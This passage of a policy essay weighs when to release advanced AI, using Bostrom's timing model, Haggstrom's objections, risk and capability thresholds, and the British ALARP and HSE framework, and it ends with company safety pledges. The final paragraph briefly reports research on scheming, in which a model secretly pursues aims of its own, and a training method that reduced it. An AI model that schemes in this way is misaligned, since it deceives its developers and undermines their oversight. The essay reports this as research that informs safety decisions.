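If the risk falls by 10% a year, the gain and loss from waiting another year cancel when the risk is about 19%. Another year of safety work would then lower the chance of disaster by about 2 percentage points, but about 2% of people would die during that year who would otherwise have survived the launch.

The waiting times below come from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the risks at launch follow from the formula.

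| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

When safety work makes little progress, launching is optimal under the model even at a very high risk, because waiting would lower that risk so little. This is the most dangerous form of a saturation rule, since it ends safety work while the risk is still very high.

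The result also depends on how much people value the distant future. If they discount later years of life by 3% a year, the wait in the first row rises from zero to 29 years.

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, then slow down as they solve the easier problems. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it. If safety tests are available, the length of the pause should depend on their results. He also warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving the work to less careful developers.

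The strongest objections concern whom the model counts. Bostrom notes that the probability of failure could also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. The model therefore treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 19% of people. Anyone who cares about future generations has a reason to consider the first much worse, because survivors in the second case could rebuild and have children.

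The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to considering only people alive today and to not discussing consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis leaves out future generations and doesn't by itself support any policy. Haggstrom replies that Bostrom is still responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first. The disagreement is mostly about values, and a better estimate of r wouldn't resolve it.

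### Applying ALARP to frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, face the same question when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares two kinds of limit. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, above which a model needs more safeguards.

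Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds because they directly address the harm people want to avoid. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a developer that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

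They mention ALARP as another way to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and leave open how much weight the cost of safeguards should get. That weight matters in their example of a company whose model raises the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon by 0.01%. If such a weapon would kill a million people on average, the added risk amounts to 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per death, removing this risk would be worth $1 billion, and a disproportion factor of 10 would raise the spending limit to $10 billion.

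In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) go further in recommending ALARP. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They claim ALARP eases this problem, because a developer could release the model once further reductions in risk would cost grossly more than they were worth.

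The claim fails if the severity really is infinite. Any measure that makes an infinite harm slightly less likely has an infinite benefit, so no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to it, and the developer could never reject such a measure as too expensive. ALARP would then require as much as the strict European rule for medical devices.

ALARP gives an answer if the harm is finite. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion is worth $80 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, a developer would have to spend up to $800 million on that reduction. For a reduction of one in a million, the limit would be $800 billion. A lower value per life would reduce both limits, but choosing between them would still require distinguishing a reduction of one in a million from one in a billion, which no existing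 test of an AI system can do.

Under British law, this uncertainty would count against the developer. To refuse a safeguard costing $800 million, the developer would have to show that it lowered the probability of extinction by less than one in a billion. The comparison becomes harder if the developer may also count the lives that delay would lose, because Bostrom expects advanced AI to save so many that both sides of the ratio become enormous and speculative.

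HSE's framework also has an upper limit, above which it regards a risk as unacceptable, and this might rule out the activity before anyone compares costs. A 1% risk of extinction over ten years gives each person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, which is ten times HSE's limit for risks to the public. Even after the best spending in Jones's main case, the risk would be almost seven times the limit. HSE didn't write its limits for AI, but cost-benefit analysis can justify ending additional safety spending while the risk is still high enough that the British framework would normally prohibit the activity.

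Feakins and colleagues make a stronger case for another part of British practice. They want developers to record how they reduced risks from design through to retirement, and they criticise developers and researchers who build a safety case around tests of a finished model. Such a record would help a reviewer see which measures a developer considered and why it rejected some of them, even if nobody could calculate a reliable disproportion factor.

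Someone also has to judge whether the developer stopped too early. A developer that applied ALARP to itself would be weighing its own costs against other people's safety. In Britain, a regulator can challenge a duty-holder's decision and a court can overrule it. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argued in 2025 that AI companies and safety organisations had taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. They wanted AI in military and other safety-critical systems to meet the limits that already apply to those systems. Koessler and colleagues also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds.

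At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. That year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies were increasingly setting capability thresholds but didn't appear to have clear limits on the probability and severity of harm. The closest they found was Google's 2018 promise to proceed with a risky application only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", which they called very vague. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but gave no figure for what was sufficient.

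Measuring how much a safety measure reduces risk isn't enough to decide when to stop spending. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. A new training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. That is a large improvement, but deciding whether to stop there would also require knowing how much harm the remaining cases could do and what it would cost to prevent them.
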